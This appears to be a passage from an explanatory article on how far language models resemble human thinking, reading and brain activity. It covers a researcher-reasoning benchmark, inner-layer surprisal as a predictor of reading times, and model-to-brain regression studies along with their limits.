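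Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the results from 1 to 5. One rating was for framing the problem as the researcher would. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without any of the researcher's papers and 3.02 with the earlier ones. Someone else's papers lowered the score to 2.74, while the researcher's other papers on the new topic raised it to 3.55. Alibaba's Qwen-3 showed the same pattern. The earlier papers helped a little in other respects, most clearly in avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised.

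The models therefore gained much more from knowing the topic than from knowing the person. But the benchmark measures thinking less directly than its title suggests, because Gu and colleagues took each researcher's reasoning from the introductions to that researcher's papers. People usually write introductions to persuade readers, after they know how the work turned out. A researcher may present an idea that came months later as the original motivation. Even a perfect score would mainly show that a model can match another kind of finished text.

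### Reading times

Language models may resemble readers more than writers, because a reader also receives words one at a time and forms expectations about what comes next. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p(word | preceding text), which is also a language model's loss on that word. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal.

At first, better language models also predicted human reading times better, but several studies then found that the largest models did worse than small ones such as the smallest GPT-2. One reason is that large models predict rare words too well, giving a high probability to words that still slow human readers down.

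Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, noticed that these studies had used only the models' final predictions. Researchers can also convert the state at an inner layer into probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The team did this for 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They then measured how much each layer's surprisal improved predictions of reading times, beyond what word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the previous two words explained.

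Surprisal from inner layers generally predicted reading times better than surprisal from final layers. In an extreme case, a dataset in which readers pressed a button to reveal each word, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the predictions more than 13 times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When the researchers used each model's best layer, large models usually predicted reading times at least as well as small ones.

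Large models have more layers, which gives them more chances of a good score. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers counted how many inner layers beat the best final layer from the same family of models. With the simplest method of converting states into probabilities, about 80 percent of the inner layers in the larger models typically did, so the result doesn't depend on a few layers that scored well by chance. However, large models did worse even with their best layer in one experiment, in which readers chose between two possible next words. They also did worse in several languages other than English.

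Which layer best predicted human responses depended on what the researchers measured. Early layers better predicted how long people's eyes first rest on a word, typically about 200 milliseconds. Later layers tended to better predict slower responses, such as the time it takes to choose between two words, or the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. This might mean that models and people process words in a similar order, with simple associations first and the wider context later. But the pattern didn't clearly extend to other measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

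The study compares people with guesses taken from inside the models, so it is evidence about the models' representations, and only weak evidence that models and people follow a similar order of steps. Surprisal from early layers was close to that of a much simpler model that counts pairs of neighbouring words, so these layers resemble people partly because they use little context, as readers with limited memories do. Surprisal also doesn't fully explain reading, since it underestimates how much sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell" slow people down.

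### Brain activity

Other researchers compare models with brain scans. They record activity in many small regions of the brain while people read, give the same sentences to a language model, and fit a regression that predicts the activity from the model's internal state. They then test the regression on sentences they didn't use to fit it. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used scans of six people reading 243 sentences. The best model scored 0.65, where 1 would mean predicting the activity as well as the noise in the scans allows.

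The main objection is that a regression can succeed because the model and the brain both respond to the same simple properties of the text, even if they process it differently. Transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, also predict brain activity to some extent. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues examined data that earlier studies had used to claim a close match. They found that a sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for everything the untrained models had predicted. These two properties, together with the meanings of individual words, accounted for most of what trained models predicted.

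Parra's experiments answer part of the objection. Three transformers trained on protein sequences instead of language were given the same sentences and showed no match with the scans. If length alone explained the language models' match, these transformers should have shown some of it. Removing the information about word order from the language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4, which suggests that the match depends on more than the meanings of individual words. However, the drop is hard to interpret, because a network that has learned to rely on word order may behave strangely in many ways without it.

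Centaur's internal states were better than Llama's at predicting the brain activity of people doing the spaceship task with other cover stories, although its training data included only choices and no brain scans. For people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by just 0.007.

Brain comparisons are therefore evidence about representations, and the evidence is strongest for fairly simple ones. They provide little evidence about the steps of a mental process, because these scans average activity over seconds, while a reader takes in several words a second. The people scanned were also reading or choosing rather than writing, so even a perfect match wouldn't show how a diarist's brain gets from a dark sky to the word "rain".
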